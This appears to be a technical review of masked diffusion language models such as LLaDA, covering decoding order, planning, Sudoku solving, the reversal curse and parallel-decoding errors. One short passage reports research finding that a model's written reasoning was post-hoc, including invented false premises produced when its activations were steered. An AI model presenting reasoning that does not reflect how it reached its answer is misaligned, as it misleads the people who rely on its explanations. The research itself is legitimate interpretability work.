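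Low-confidence remasking clearly postpones harder answers. The network's average confidence in the answer tokens falls from about 0.99 at D1 to 0.55 at D4, and it commits the answer later at each level. With left-to-right decoding, which ignores confidence, the commit step hardly rises. The pattern is weaker on MATH-500, where the network commits the answer at about step 49 for the easiest problems and between steps 68 and 73 for the three harder levels.

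It is less clear that postponing the answer lets LLaDA reason first. On D1, the program commits the answer by step 10, when it has filled only about ten positions, too few for written reasoning. The retrieval part doesn't become reliable until step 87, yet 99 per cent of the answers are correct. The network must have found the three numbers and added them without first writing them down.

D2 follows a similar pattern, with the answer at step 12.8 and reliable retrieval at step 49. These two levels make up 63 per cent of the benchmark. On D4, retrieval comes long before the answer, but only one of the 109 answers is correct.

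That leaves D3 as the level where postponement could matter most. But even if left-to-right decoding failed every D3 problem, this would lower its overall score by only about nine points, so the delay there could explain most of the 10.1-point gap only under extreme assumptions. The correct D3 answers also came early, around step 30 on average, so the wrong ones must have come much later than the overall average of 63. The timing of correct answers therefore isn't evidence that waiting helps, but it doesn't show that waiting does harm either, since the problems that LLaDA finds easier are likely to be answered both sooner and correctly.

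### Similar difficulty and long rows

Yu and colleagues find that order robustness weakens under two conditions. One is that the answer and the information it depends on are about equally hard to predict. They cite D2, where finding the numbers and combining them are both fairly easy. A confidence rule then gives no good reason to postpone the answer. After about step 20, accuracy stopped improving on D2 but rose from 25 to 35 per cent on D3 by the end of the run.

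Part of this contrast arises because the program never changes a committed token, so D2 accuracy can't improve much once most answers are in place, whatever the network computes later. The result still fits the proposed cause, because the rule did commit many wrong answers early. The network's confidence in an answer doesn't always reflect how much working the problem needs.

The other condition is a long row of masks. With 64 masks, retrieval became reliable within 4 to 11 steps at every level. With 256, it took 20 to 87 steps, and accuracy then improved less. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network estimates relative difficulty less accurately when it has to predict more tokens at once. But harder problems need more tokens to leave space for reasoning.

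The delay may also come from uncertainty about where the text belongs, which is how Seunggeun Kim and colleagues explain left-to-right order. The retrieval part comes last in the answer-first format, and a longer row gives it more possible starting points. The network could have identified all the numbers while its predictions for the retrieval part still mixed tokens from different possible layouts.

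Generating text in blocks, the usual remedy for long sequences, would remove most of the freedom that order robustness depends on. An answer in the first dozen positions falls in the first block, so with blocks of 32 tokens and one token generated per step, the model must fix the answer by step 32.

### Delaying the answer on purpose

A stricter test delays the answer directly instead of relying on confidence to do so. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) reserved one position for the answer to a four-option question before generation began. They then compared delaying that position with delaying a reasoning token by the same amount. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy in LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream.

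The control is needed because any delay changes the order and context of later predictions. The experiment shows that committing the answer later helps beyond this general effect. It covers only one-token answers chosen from four options, so the benefit may differ in size for longer answers.

Yeom and colleagues also found that free decoding often commits the final answer before the reasoning that precedes it in the text. They call such responses answer-first. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, they compared free decoding with a rule that could commit tokens only near the leftmost mask. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning widened the accuracy gap between the two, and free decoding also produced more answer-first responses. On MATH-500, both LLaDA models filled most of a short row with reasoning after they had committed the answer. Restricting the order helped less as this late reasoning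 disappeared. Dream wrote little after its answer and showed a different pattern of accuracy.

In this setting, the model generates later content first and does worse. It fills in reasoning around an answer already in place, which meets the first half of the definition of planning, but the reasoning comes too late to correct the answer.

### Predicting the answer before committing it

The network may favour the right answer long before the program commits it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded LLaDA's most likely token at every position throughout each run. For GSM8K problems that the model eventually solved, they noted the first step at which these tokens matched the correct answer. The table shows the share of solved problems that had reached this point:

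| Decoding rule | After a quarter of the steps | After half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" added as a suffix | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, no blocks | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The often-quoted figure of 97 per cent comes from random order, which few systems use. The more usual rule gives 24 per cent. Random order also places tokens throughout the row, so a quarter of the way through a run the network's input already contains fragments of every part of the solution.

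Adding the suffix had a surprisingly large effect. The word "Answer:" shows the network where the answer belongs but contains no information about the problem. This suggests that in many runs without the suffix, the network had more trouble placing the number than computing it.

These percentages don't measure how reliable an early prediction is, because they leave out the problems that LLaDA got wrong. They are also inflated by the use of 256 masks, since LLaDA's GSM8K solutions are often much shorter. When generating in blocks, LLaDA may have finished a short solution by the halfway point and use the remaining steps to generate end-of-text tokens.

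Li, Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence with Prophet, a rule that acts on the early prediction. Prophet measures the gap between the network's two highest raw token scores at each answer position. When the average gap passes a threshold, it fills every remaining mask in one step. The threshold falls as the run progresses, so stopping earlier requires a larger gap. In rows of 128 masks, Prophet stopped after about 74 steps on average and scored 72.7 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 71.3 for the full run. In Horvitz and colleagues' test, LLaDA's solutions filled most of a row of that length, so the steps saved probably weren't all for padding. The model could often get the answer right without committing the rest of its reasoning one token at a time.

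Prophet doesn't show that the early answer shaped the reasoning, since the network could have predicted both from the problem text. To test for an influence, researchers would need to put a different number in the answer position and check whether the reasoning changed to support it.

### Harder problems and sequential order

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, argue that masked diffusion models work out of order only when a problem is easy. Filling many positions at once conflicts with reasoning in which each step depends on the previous one, which they call the parallel–sequential contradiction. For the equation x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model may write the formula for the discriminant and the solution x = −1 within a few decoding steps, then fill in the working between them. Over 47 per cent of answers to simple problems appeared in the first 30 per cent of decoding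 steps, while answers to complex problems came later and the order was closer to left to right.

Both papers find that models postpone hard answers. They seem to disagree because Yu and colleagues present late answers as an advantage of diffusion, but the two papers use different formats. Postponing the answer makes the order look autoregressive in an ordinary solution, where the answer comes at the end, and less autoregressive in the answer-first format. A return to left-to-right order on hard problems may therefore mean only that the rule left the least certain tokens until last.

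The choice of models could also have contributed. Chen and colleagues examined generation order in TraDo and in d1, a version of LLaDA trained further with reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues list a block length of four for TraDo, so it generates almost left to right on any problem.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that sequential tasks lead a model to generate sequentially. They define a task as serial if a tiny change at the start leads to a completely different later state, and argue that skipping ahead in such a task means predicting something with high entropy. But a result can be sensitive to the starting point without being uncertain. A long calculation has one correct result, so the result's entropy given the problem is zero, even if changing one number slightly would alter it completely. A network has difficulty producing that result immediately because it can do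 only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and the proof doesn't model this limit.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with prompts are easier to interpret. A standard request to reason step by step lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 48.0 to 35.6 per cent on BigGSM, a set of arithmetic problems that need long solutions, and from 75.4 to 73.5 per cent on GSM8K. Dream's score fell on GSM8K and did not change on BigGSM. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the conflict between sequential instructions and parallel decoding. Yeom and colleagues' results suggest a more specific cause: such a prompt can lead the model to write more of its reasoning after the answer.

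### Filling order in Sudoku

Sudoku is a cleaner test of order because every digit has a fixed position. Some cells follow directly from the digits already in the grid, while others become clear only after several more are in place, and neither kind appears in reading order. Kim and colleagues, whose theory predicts that a good order lets a model avoid problems it has learned badly, trained a masked diffusion model with six million parameters on Sudoku puzzles. They then changed only the decoding rule. The harder puzzles in the second column need strategies that the training puzzles didn't, including trial and error. The figures are the percentages of puzzles solved:

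| Decoding rule | Ordinary puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Top probability | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| Top-two margin | **89.5** | **49.9** |

Every row uses the same network, so the gain from 6.9 to 89.5 per cent is due to the rule for choosing which cells to fill. Kim and colleagues explain the difference between the two confidence rules by cells with two plausible digits. Top-probability selection may fill such a cell early, while the margin rule leaves it for later, when other digits may have made one of the two clearly more likely.

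Top-probability selection doesn't always perform this poorly. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) used Sudoku puzzles from the same source and solved 80.2 per cent with top-probability selection and 12.1 per cent in random order. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to match people with attributes, both confidence rules solved about 98 per cent and random order 77 per cent. The advantage of a confident-first order is therefore well supported, but the large gap between the two confidence rules may depend on how researchers train and run the model.

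Kim and colleagues also trained autoregressive models with 42 million parameters. One trained without information about a good solving order solved 9.7 per cent of the ordinary puzzles. Another, trained on examples that included a suitable order for each puzzle, solved 87.2 per cent, almost as many as the diffusion model with the margin rule. So a good order also helps an autoregressive model, but its training data must include that order, while the diffusion model derived its order from its own predictions. The diffusion model also did better on the harder puzzles, where the autoregressive model trained with solving orders solved 32.6 per cent.

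Here, a digit in the bottom row counts as planned if the program commits it before a cell in the top row and the digit narrows the choices for that cell. This is a modest form of planning, because the margin rule uses only the current predictions. It doesn't test a digit's consequences before committing it, and it can't correct a mistake afterward.

Zhong and colleagues report that masked diffusion models learn an "easy-to-hard" strategy on Sudoku, filling in the most certain cells first and using them to work out the rest. But their Sudoku experiment measures how many grids each model completes correctly, not the order in which it fills the cells. Because a confidence rule fills the most certain positions first by design, showing that the model had learned this strategy would also require comparing the recorded order with an independent measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits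 that the rules still allow in a cell. Blocks also limit the strategy, since a row written as a list of numbers with commas and brackets takes about 20 tokens, and a block of 32 therefore covers less than two rows.

### Commit order and the order of computation

A decoding log shows when the program commits each token, but not when the network computes it. In a masked diffusion model, each masked position has an internal vector that other positions can use through attention. Even when the program discards the prediction at that position, the computation behind it may have influenced the token that the program commits. He, Welleck and Fried call these uncommitted positions latent tokens.

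To measure how much masked positions contribute, the researchers trained a version of the model in which these positions couldn't attend to one another. Accuracy fell from 80.2 to 68.1 per cent on Sudoku and from 96.9 to 71.5 per cent on Zebra puzzles. Both versions used top-probability selection, so the drop suggests that the network uses masked positions when it fills in others.

They then gave a left-to-right model the same resource. Its input contains masks for all the later positions, and its training requires it to predict every one of them, but the program commits only the next token and discards the other predictions. These are the accuracies in per cent, including results for Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target number by combining five given numbers:

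| Model and order | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Left-to-right model that predicts all later tokens | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Masked diffusion, top probability | **80.2** | **96.9** | **27.3** |

The first two models commit their tokens in the same order, yet the second solves almost ten times as many Sudoku puzzles. Commit order therefore can't explain the whole difference between autoregressive and diffusion models on such tasks, though the last two rows show that it still matters a great deal.

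The second model does more computation per token and has no causal mask, so its advantage might not come from predicting later tokens. To test this on 36-by-36 Sudoku grids, He, Welleck and Fried kept the architecture and the extra masked positions but trained the model to predict only the next token. Adding more masked positions then made the results worse, but it improved them when the model was also trained to predict the tokens at those positions. The benefit therefore depends on training the model to predict later tokens, not just on the extra computation.

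Latent tokens may also explain why LLaDA scores 47.2 per cent on ReasonOrderQA with left-to-right decoding. The program commits the answer first, but the masks reserved for the reasoning are already in the input, and the network can use them for computation while it predicts the answer. Qwen has no such positions to the right of the token it is predicting. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by removing those masks from LLaDA's input.

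Even an ordinary autoregressive model can represent content that it hasn't yet written. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a linear probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations just before it began its written reasoning. When the experimenters shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the model changed its answer. In some cases, it reached a wrong answer by inventing false premises or drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

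This comes closer to the full definition of planning than any of the experiments on LLaDA's written answers. The model committed every token from left to right, but the answer was at least partly settled before the reasoning, and altering the internal state behind it affected the text in between. The paper interprets the direction as a set of concepts relevant to the task, and doesn't claim to have found a dedicated "answer" signal.

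A comparable experiment on LLaDA would change the internal vector at a masked answer position, leave the position masked, and check whether the reasoning tokens the model unmasks next shift towards the new answer. Without such a test, an early answer in a diffusion model's decoding log is weak evidence about which model plans, and so is a late answer in autoregressive text.

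## Tests of the reversal curse

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that need "B is A". LLaDA's developers say their model overcomes it.

### The original finding

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people. For one group, the sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another group, they put the description first. The questions then ran in both directions. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out, each description fits only one person, so a reversed question has a single right answer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

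| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When GPT-3 was given the description of someone whose name had come first in training, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Using larger models, rewording each fact and adding other facts in both orders didn't help. Models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so the failure is in recalling learned facts, not in the logic.

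The reversal curse appears weaker for real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they don't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. More recently, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reversed ones. The gap disappeared when the question included a list of possible answers, which the paper takes as a sign that models know the association in both directions but can't always recall it. But the list contains the right name, so a model could start from that name, recall the description in the trained direction and check that it matches the question.

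The left-to-right loss explains why the curse can arise. For a text of two tokens, training raises

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

and no term asks for x₁ given x₂. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe this as a general problem of order. By the chain rule, the product p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂) should give the same result, but a network can be excellent at one pair of predictions and useless at the other. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove an extreme case for a simplified one-layer autoregressive model. As it trains on the sequence AB, its probability of B given A approaches one, while its probability of A given B stays exactly at chance.

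### Three abilities under one name

Researchers use the term for at least three different tasks:

- Reciting a text backwards: given a line of a poem, produce the line before it. This needs memory of the wording but no understanding of what the lines mean.
- Recalling a fact from its other end: given "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", produce the name.
- Inferring an inverse relation: after learning "Alice's child is Bob", answer who Bob's parent is. The model has to recall Alice from Bob and also know that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

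A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Some relations also have no valid inverse. For example, "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates the order of the training text from the meaning of the relation in autoregressive models. It attributes reversal failures to the order of the text, and finds that they largely disappear when the training text shows both orders.

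### LLaDA's poem test

Nie and colleagues tested the first ability with 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems. Each model had to produce either the next line or the preceding one, with no fine-tuning for the task. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Next line | Preceding line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **82.7** | 34.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
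| LLaDA | 48.8 | **42.4** | 6.4 |

LLaDA's gap is small partly because its forward score is low. A model that could not complete any poems would score zero in both directions and have no gap. The ratio of reversal to forward accuracy is a fairer comparison, and LLaDA still does best on it, at 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Qwen and 41 per cent for GPT-4o.

LLaDA's advantage on preceding lines is modest in absolute terms. It beat Qwen by 4.4 points, or about 22 poems. If the two models' errors were independent, the 95 per cent margin on that difference would be about six points, so the lead could be chance. The 8.1-point lead over GPT-4o is less likely to be chance.

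The models also differ in much more than generation order. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, and Nie and colleagues attribute the other models' strong forward scores to larger datasets and more computing power. More data could raise both the forward and reversal scores or mainly the forward one, depending on how often people quote the lines out of order. The test also doesn't require LLaDA to write from right to left, because the known line is in the prompt and the answer comes after it in normal word order.

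### Fine-tuning on one direction

A controlled test teaches every model the same facts in one direction. Jeon, Shin and colleagues did this with LLaDA, Dream and three autoregressive models, using family relations and T-REx, a set of facts linking an entity to a description. This table gives the accuracy in per cent, with the trained direction first and the reverse second:

| Training direction | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
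|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7 / 48.3 | 62.0 / **50.0** | 89.9 / 0.5 | 99.0 / 3.0 |
| Child to parent | 87.7 / 43.7 | 83.0 / **54.0** | 89.0 / 1.4 | 100.0 / 1.0 |
| T-REx | 92.3 / **81.5** | 83.0 / 35.0 | 89.8 / 2.3 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

In all three rows, the Qwen models scored at least 89 per cent in the trained direction but no more than 3 per cent in reverse, which makes this much stronger evidence than the poem test. Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat better in reverse but never exceeded 15.9 per cent. Dream's weaker result on T-REx could be a remnant of its autoregressive training, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues suggest, but Dream did slightly better than LLaDA on family relations. Both diffusion models still lost accuracy in reverse, so they show a weaker form of the curse.

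### DiffER and the effect of wording

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) emphasise this remaining loss in *DiffER*. They first trained the base LLaDA with random masks on 1,513 statements such as "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer questions, using one question format at a time. Each row in this table is a separately trained model, each column is a shortened test question, and the figures are accuracies in per cent. The first two questions ask for the parent, B, and the last two for the child, A.

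| Format in training | A's parent | Whose child A is | Whose parent B is | B's child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's parent is whom? | **92.00** | 24.45 | 24.92 | 46.73 |
| A is whose child? | 6.15 | **83.28** | 13.28 | 0.26 |
| B is whose parent? | 10.44 | 14.14 | **82.68** | 19.76 |
| B's child is whom? | 47.85 | 0.99 | 12.03 | **94.84** |

Much of the failure on this dataset comes from dependence on the exact wording of the question. In the first row, the model's accuracy fell from 92.00 to 46.73 per cent when the question was reversed, but to 24.45 per cent when the question kept the direction and changed the wording. Over all four rows, accuracy averages 15.6 per cent on reworded questions in the trained direction and 19.8 per cent on reversed ones. The best transfer is between "Who is A's parent?" and "Who is B's child?", which run in opposite directions but have the same form.

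Data on companies and their chief executives gives the opposite result. A model trained to name the chief executive scored 83.74 per cent on the familiar question and 77.78 per cent on a reworded one, but below 0.4 per cent on both reversed questions. It failed at reversal as completely as GPT-3 did. He, Wei and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data. Shared surnames may also have made the family questions easier to reverse, since a parent's surname, such as De La Garza, narrows down the child's name.

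The training procedure may also have caused part of the failure. In the question-answering stage, the program masked only the answer, so it trained a single direction, much as an autoregressive loss would. This stage lasted 50 passes through the data, compared with three for the stage that masked the whole statement. The experiment also had no autoregressive model for comparison, so it can't show how much the diffusion training helped.

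### What DiffER's training recovers

He, Wei and colleagues classify 26.97 per cent of the errors as fragmented names, in which the model produces only part of the right name. In one, the model identified the right person but misspelled the name, answering "Charles Bhermerhorn" instead of "Charles Schermerhorn". In a different kind of error, the model named Betty Sue Palmer as Johnny Depp's child. They call this answer unrelated, but Palmer was Depp's mother, so the model had recalled a real family connection but given the wrong relation.

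Their method, DiffER, adds three changes to the training:

- Whole-entity masking hides every token of a name whenever it hides one of them, so the network can't complete "New" with "York" from the neighbouring word alone.
- Symmetric alignment adds 200 of the facts in both directions.
- Inverse relation modelling adds 200 examples such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's [blank]", where the model has to supply "child".

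The gains are small. For the model trained on "A's parent is whom?", accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 46.73 to 49.83 per cent. Accuracy on the trained question rose by almost twice as much, from 92.00 to 97.75 per cent. On the company data, scores in the reversed direction rose from about 0.3 to just under 3 per cent. Dream's score in the reversed direction rose from 21.28 to 23.73 per cent.

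Even the 3.1-point gain on the family data may not reflect generalisation. DiffER drew the 200 two-way facts from the same 1,513 pairs, and the scores are consistent with a test that used all of those pairs. If so, the model had seen the reverse of 13 per cent of the test facts in training, more than enough to account for the gain. The separate effects of the three changes don't clearly support the paper's diagnosis either. DiffER credits the added data with most of the improvement in reverse, but whole-entity masking alone reached 48.84 per cent on "Who is B's child?", compared with 47.79 per cent from symmetric alignment.

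### How masked training can carry over

Random masking sometimes turns "A is B" into "[mask] is B", which trains the network to predict A from B, a prediction that the left-to-right loss leaves out. But the mask is to the left of B in this training example and to the right of B in the reversed question, "B is [mask]". Jeon, Shin and colleagues ask why learning to fill the mask in the first position should help with filling it in the second.

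Their answer separates what a network stores from where it looks. In a simplified one-layer model, the score for A at masked position i is

score(A) = Σⱼ α(i, j) · Y(A, xⱼ)

where α(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and Y(A, xⱼ) is the strength with which the token at j supports A. Position affects only α. Suppose that Y(A, B) is 6 and that the mask gives B half of its attention in the trained arrangement and a fifth in the reversed one. B then adds 3.0 to the score of A in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If training on "[mask] is B" raises Y(A, B) to 8, the contributions become 4.0 and 1.6, so the reversed question benefits as well, though by less.

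This only works if the mask still attends to B after the reversal. Jeon, Shin and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average under RoPE, the method that LLaDA and Dream use to encode position. The proof assumes a particular statistical relation between the vectors involved, and they don't claim that real models satisfy it.

They tested the account by changing only the position encoding in a one-layer masked model. Its training sequences always had a lower-case letter somewhere to the left of its upper-case partner, and the model had to recover the lower-case letter in both arrangements. With sequences of ten tokens, the results in per cent were:

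| Position encoding | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, which mixes position into the stored content | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE, which rotates the vectors that set attention | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi, which adds a distance term to attention | 99.7 | **99.8** |

An autoregressive model scored 99.8 per cent on questions in the trained direction and 0 per cent on reversed ones. The three masked models had the same objective but differed in how well they reversed facts, so masking alone doesn't determine this ability. Training the full-sized LLaDA on one direction also steadily raised the probability of the right answer to reversed questions, though it remained lower than in the trained direction. This fits the theory, but the theorems don't cover interactions among LLaDA's many layers.

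Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied BERT and Gemma models trained with masks, neither of which is a diffusion model. They found that the internal state for recalling B from A was far from the state for recalling A from B, and concluded that the two directions are probably separate entries in memory. This is compatible with the one-layer theory, which also has two entries, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B). In that theory, the second entry serves both "[mask] is B" and "B is [mask]". In neither account does the network derive one direction of a fact from the other.

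The mechanism gives a reason why LLaDA can recall Alice from Bob, but not how it matches a question about Bob's parent to the reverse of a fact about Alice's child. A model that reversed everything would make new mistakes. Kitouni and colleagues tested for such mistakes with chains of three entities, in which the middle one has a different neighbour on each side. A masked model trained with varying masking rates answered every question correctly in both directions. An autoregressive model trained on the chains in both orders, with the reversed copies unmarked, gave the wrong neighbour 44 per cent of the time. Marking the reversed copies removed these errors.

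### Masked training with left-to-right generation

The benefit could come from training on masked text or from the freedom to fill in tokens in any order when answering. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) changed only the training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a prompt containing a document with random tokens masked and trained it to write out the complete document. The model kept its causal mask and answered ordinary questions from left to right at test time.

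These are the scores on reversed questions, without paraphrases in the training data. They give the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer, which is more lenient than an exact match:

| Model and training | Name first | Description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, masked | 91.3 | 79.0 | **69.6** | 77.8 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
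| Llama, reverse training | 12.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning | **94.9** | **92.3** | 59.8 | **93.0** |

Masked fine-tuning raised Llama's scores from near zero to about LLaDA's level on the first three sets, and above it on the fourth. When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked document in the prompt with random tokens, the gain disappeared, so it didn't come from the longer prompt. An autoregressive model can therefore largely overcome the reversal curse without bidirectional attention or a free generation order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already found that a change in training raised Llama's score on reversed questions by about 70 points.

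Coda-Forno and colleagues found that when training never masked the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0 per cent on all three datasets where they could run the test. On the set of fictitious celebrities, it had been 86.4 per cent for BERT and 45.0 per cent for Gemma. Masking this name wasn't always enough, since a BERT-style model trained from scratch on a simple artificial dataset reversed facts reliably only when training masked both names.

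Training on every masking pattern isn't necessary, at least during fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues found that a fixed masking rate of 0.5 or 0.75 could work as well as a random one. But when Kitouni and colleagues trained models from scratch with a fixed rate, the models scored only 21 and 22 per cent in the two directions on a simple retrieval task that models trained with varying rates solved completely. One reason they give is that names often have several tokens. If each token is masked independently, a rate of 0.15 hides all of a three-token name 0.3 per cent of the time, a rate of 0.5 does so 12.5 per cent of the time, and a rate drawn evenly between 0 and 1 does so 25 per cent of the time.

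The masked models' advantage on reversed questions shrinks on realistic text. After training on Wikipedia passages, a masked model with 100 million parameters answered 7.9 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with 4.3 per cent for an autoregressive model of the same size. On forward questions, the autoregressive model scored 14 per cent and the masked model 11 per cent. Masked models can also be slow to learn the reverse direction. On invented biographies, the masked model eventually reached 68 per cent accuracy on reversed questions, but it was still improving long after its forward accuracy had reached 100 per cent.

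### Reverse training

Reverse training also changes the direction of learning while keeping sequential generation. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train an autoregressive model on each text twice, once in normal order and once reversed, keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. They report far better results on reversal tasks than standard training achieves with the same amount of compute.

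Names must stay intact when training text is reversed. If the program reverses every token, the model learns to produce "Barrington Daphne" after the description and never practises the correct answer, "Daphne Barrington". In Kitouni and colleagues' retrieval task, reversing every token left backward accuracy at zero, while reversing the order of whole entities solved the task. Masked training doesn't need anyone to mark the names beforehand.

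Reverse training helped much less in Pan and colleagues' experiments, even though they also kept entities intact. Their datasets were small, with 30 facts in each direction for the fictitious people, which may be too few for a model to learn to use reversed text. The method can work, but its benefit seems to depend on how much reversed text the model is trained on.

### The effect of unmasking order alone

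None of these studies tests one trained diffusion model on the same reversed questions under several decoding rules. There is reason to expect little difference between the rules, because the model has the whole question as input from the first step. The answer is also usually a name of a few tokens, so left-to-right and confidence-based decoding can differ in only a few ways. The model must recall A from B before it commits any part of the name, whichever part comes first.

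Fragmented names may be an exception. Generating several tokens at once can combine parts of different names, and generating a common surname first may lead to the wrong person. He, Wei and colleagues attribute fragmentation to training, but they could test whether the generation procedure causes it by generating the same answers one token at a time in different orders.

With a masked diffusion model, a user can also avoid the reversal by placing the blank before the known text. To find Bob's parent, a user can give LLaDA "[mask]'s child is Bob" instead of a question with the answer at the end. This prompt follows the word order of the training text, and LLaDA gave the correct name a higher probability in that order. However, the user has to know how the training text was worded, and the advantage comes from the position of the blank rather than the order in which the model fills in masked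 tokens.

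## Errors particular to each way of generating

Experimenters can separately test the effects of how many tokens a masked diffusion model commits per step and the order in which it fills positions. Errors caused by committing several tokens at once disappear when the model commits one token per step, in any order. Errors caused by the order remain at one token per step but disappear when the model decodes left to right.

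### Tokens that do not fit each other

*ParallelBench* is a benchmark built to expose the mismatched words that parallel decoding can produce, such as "New City" in place of "New York" or "Mexico City". In ten of its 17 tasks, the model is given a queue of customers and has to copy, sort, reverse or shuffle their names, or replace, insert or remove one person. In five others, it writes a short text, such as a sentence containing four given words, and a grammar checker marks the text as correct or incorrect. The other two are small number and symbol puzzles.

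In two of the queue tasks, the model has to replace one person, and the tasks differ only in whether the prompt or the model chooses which one. When the prompt gives the position, each name in the answer follows from the prompt alone. When the model chooses, the names depend on one another, because exactly one of them has to change. At one token per step, LLaDA 1.5 solved fewer than half of the problems where the position was given and nearly all of those where it could replace anyone. As the number of tokens per step rose, accuracy stayed stable when the position was given but fell quickly when the model chose. Accuracy on shuffling fell even faster, from nearly perfect to zero.

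Even a perfect network would sometimes fail at these tasks if it fills several positions at once. Suppose that each name is one token and the network shuffles four names, filling two positions per step. In the first step, it draws two names independently, and they differ with probability 3/4. In the second, two names remain for two positions, and the draws differ with probability 1/2. The network therefore succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if it fills all four positions at once and 100 per cent if it fills them one by one.

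A confidence threshold of 0.9 prevents this error in shuffling. No name has a probability above 1/2 until only one position is left, so the program commits one name at a time. The same threshold fails when the program has to replace a random person in a long queue. In a queue of n people, each position keeps its old name with probability (n − 1)/n, which exceeds 0.9 when n is more than ten. A greedy program then commits all the old names at once and replaces nobody, even though each prediction is exact.

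Fine-tuning LLaDA 1.5 on the queue tasks raised its accuracy to nearly 100 per cent on every task when it generated one token per step. With parallel decoding, it still failed at shuffling and random replacement, as the total correlation bound predicts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy but took eight times as many output tokens.

Left-to-right decoding removes these mismatches only when it generates one token per step. Small blocks lowered the grammar scores in the writing tasks, because neighbouring words depend on each other, but they helped in the queue tasks, where the names that must agree are further apart.

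Autoregressive models don't make this kind of error, because they draw each token after fixing the previous one. They did better at shuffling queues of 5 to 20 people than at reversing them. Mercury, the commercial diffusion model, reversed the queues almost perfectly but became much worse at shuffling as the queues grew longer.

Poor pairs of tokens can also occur without parallel generation. Greedy selection can miss the most common pair even when the model generates one token per step, as in the earlier example of American state names, and an autoregressive model can make the same mistake.

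### End-of-text tokens committed too early

LLaDA can give shorter answers when it has more masked positions to fill. In *Rainbow Padding*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) asked the instruction-tuned model for a recursive factorial function. It wrote the function when given 128 masks, but when given 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens.

They trace the failure to the end-of-text padding in the tuning data. Near the end of a long row, the network gives end-of-text tokens a probability close to one before the program has committed any tokens, so a confidence rule commits one there early. This makes end-of-text more likely even ten positions further left, and the padding spreads back towards the prompt.

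To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues tuned the base LLaDA with two kinds of padding. One repeated the end-of-text token as usual. The other, rainbow padding, used a single end-of-text token followed by a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens, so that no single token dominated the far positions. With 1,024 masks, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Padding | Blocks | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average length of MATH answers |
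|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text | 1 | 0.9 | 40.2 | 20.7 | 1.4 tokens |
| End-of-text | 16 | 25.7 | 76.5 | **41.5** | 305.4 tokens |
| Rainbow | 1 | **34.3** | **79.6** | 40.2 | 285.7 tokens |
| Rainbow | 16 | **34.3** | 78.0 | 39.6 | 284.4 tokens |

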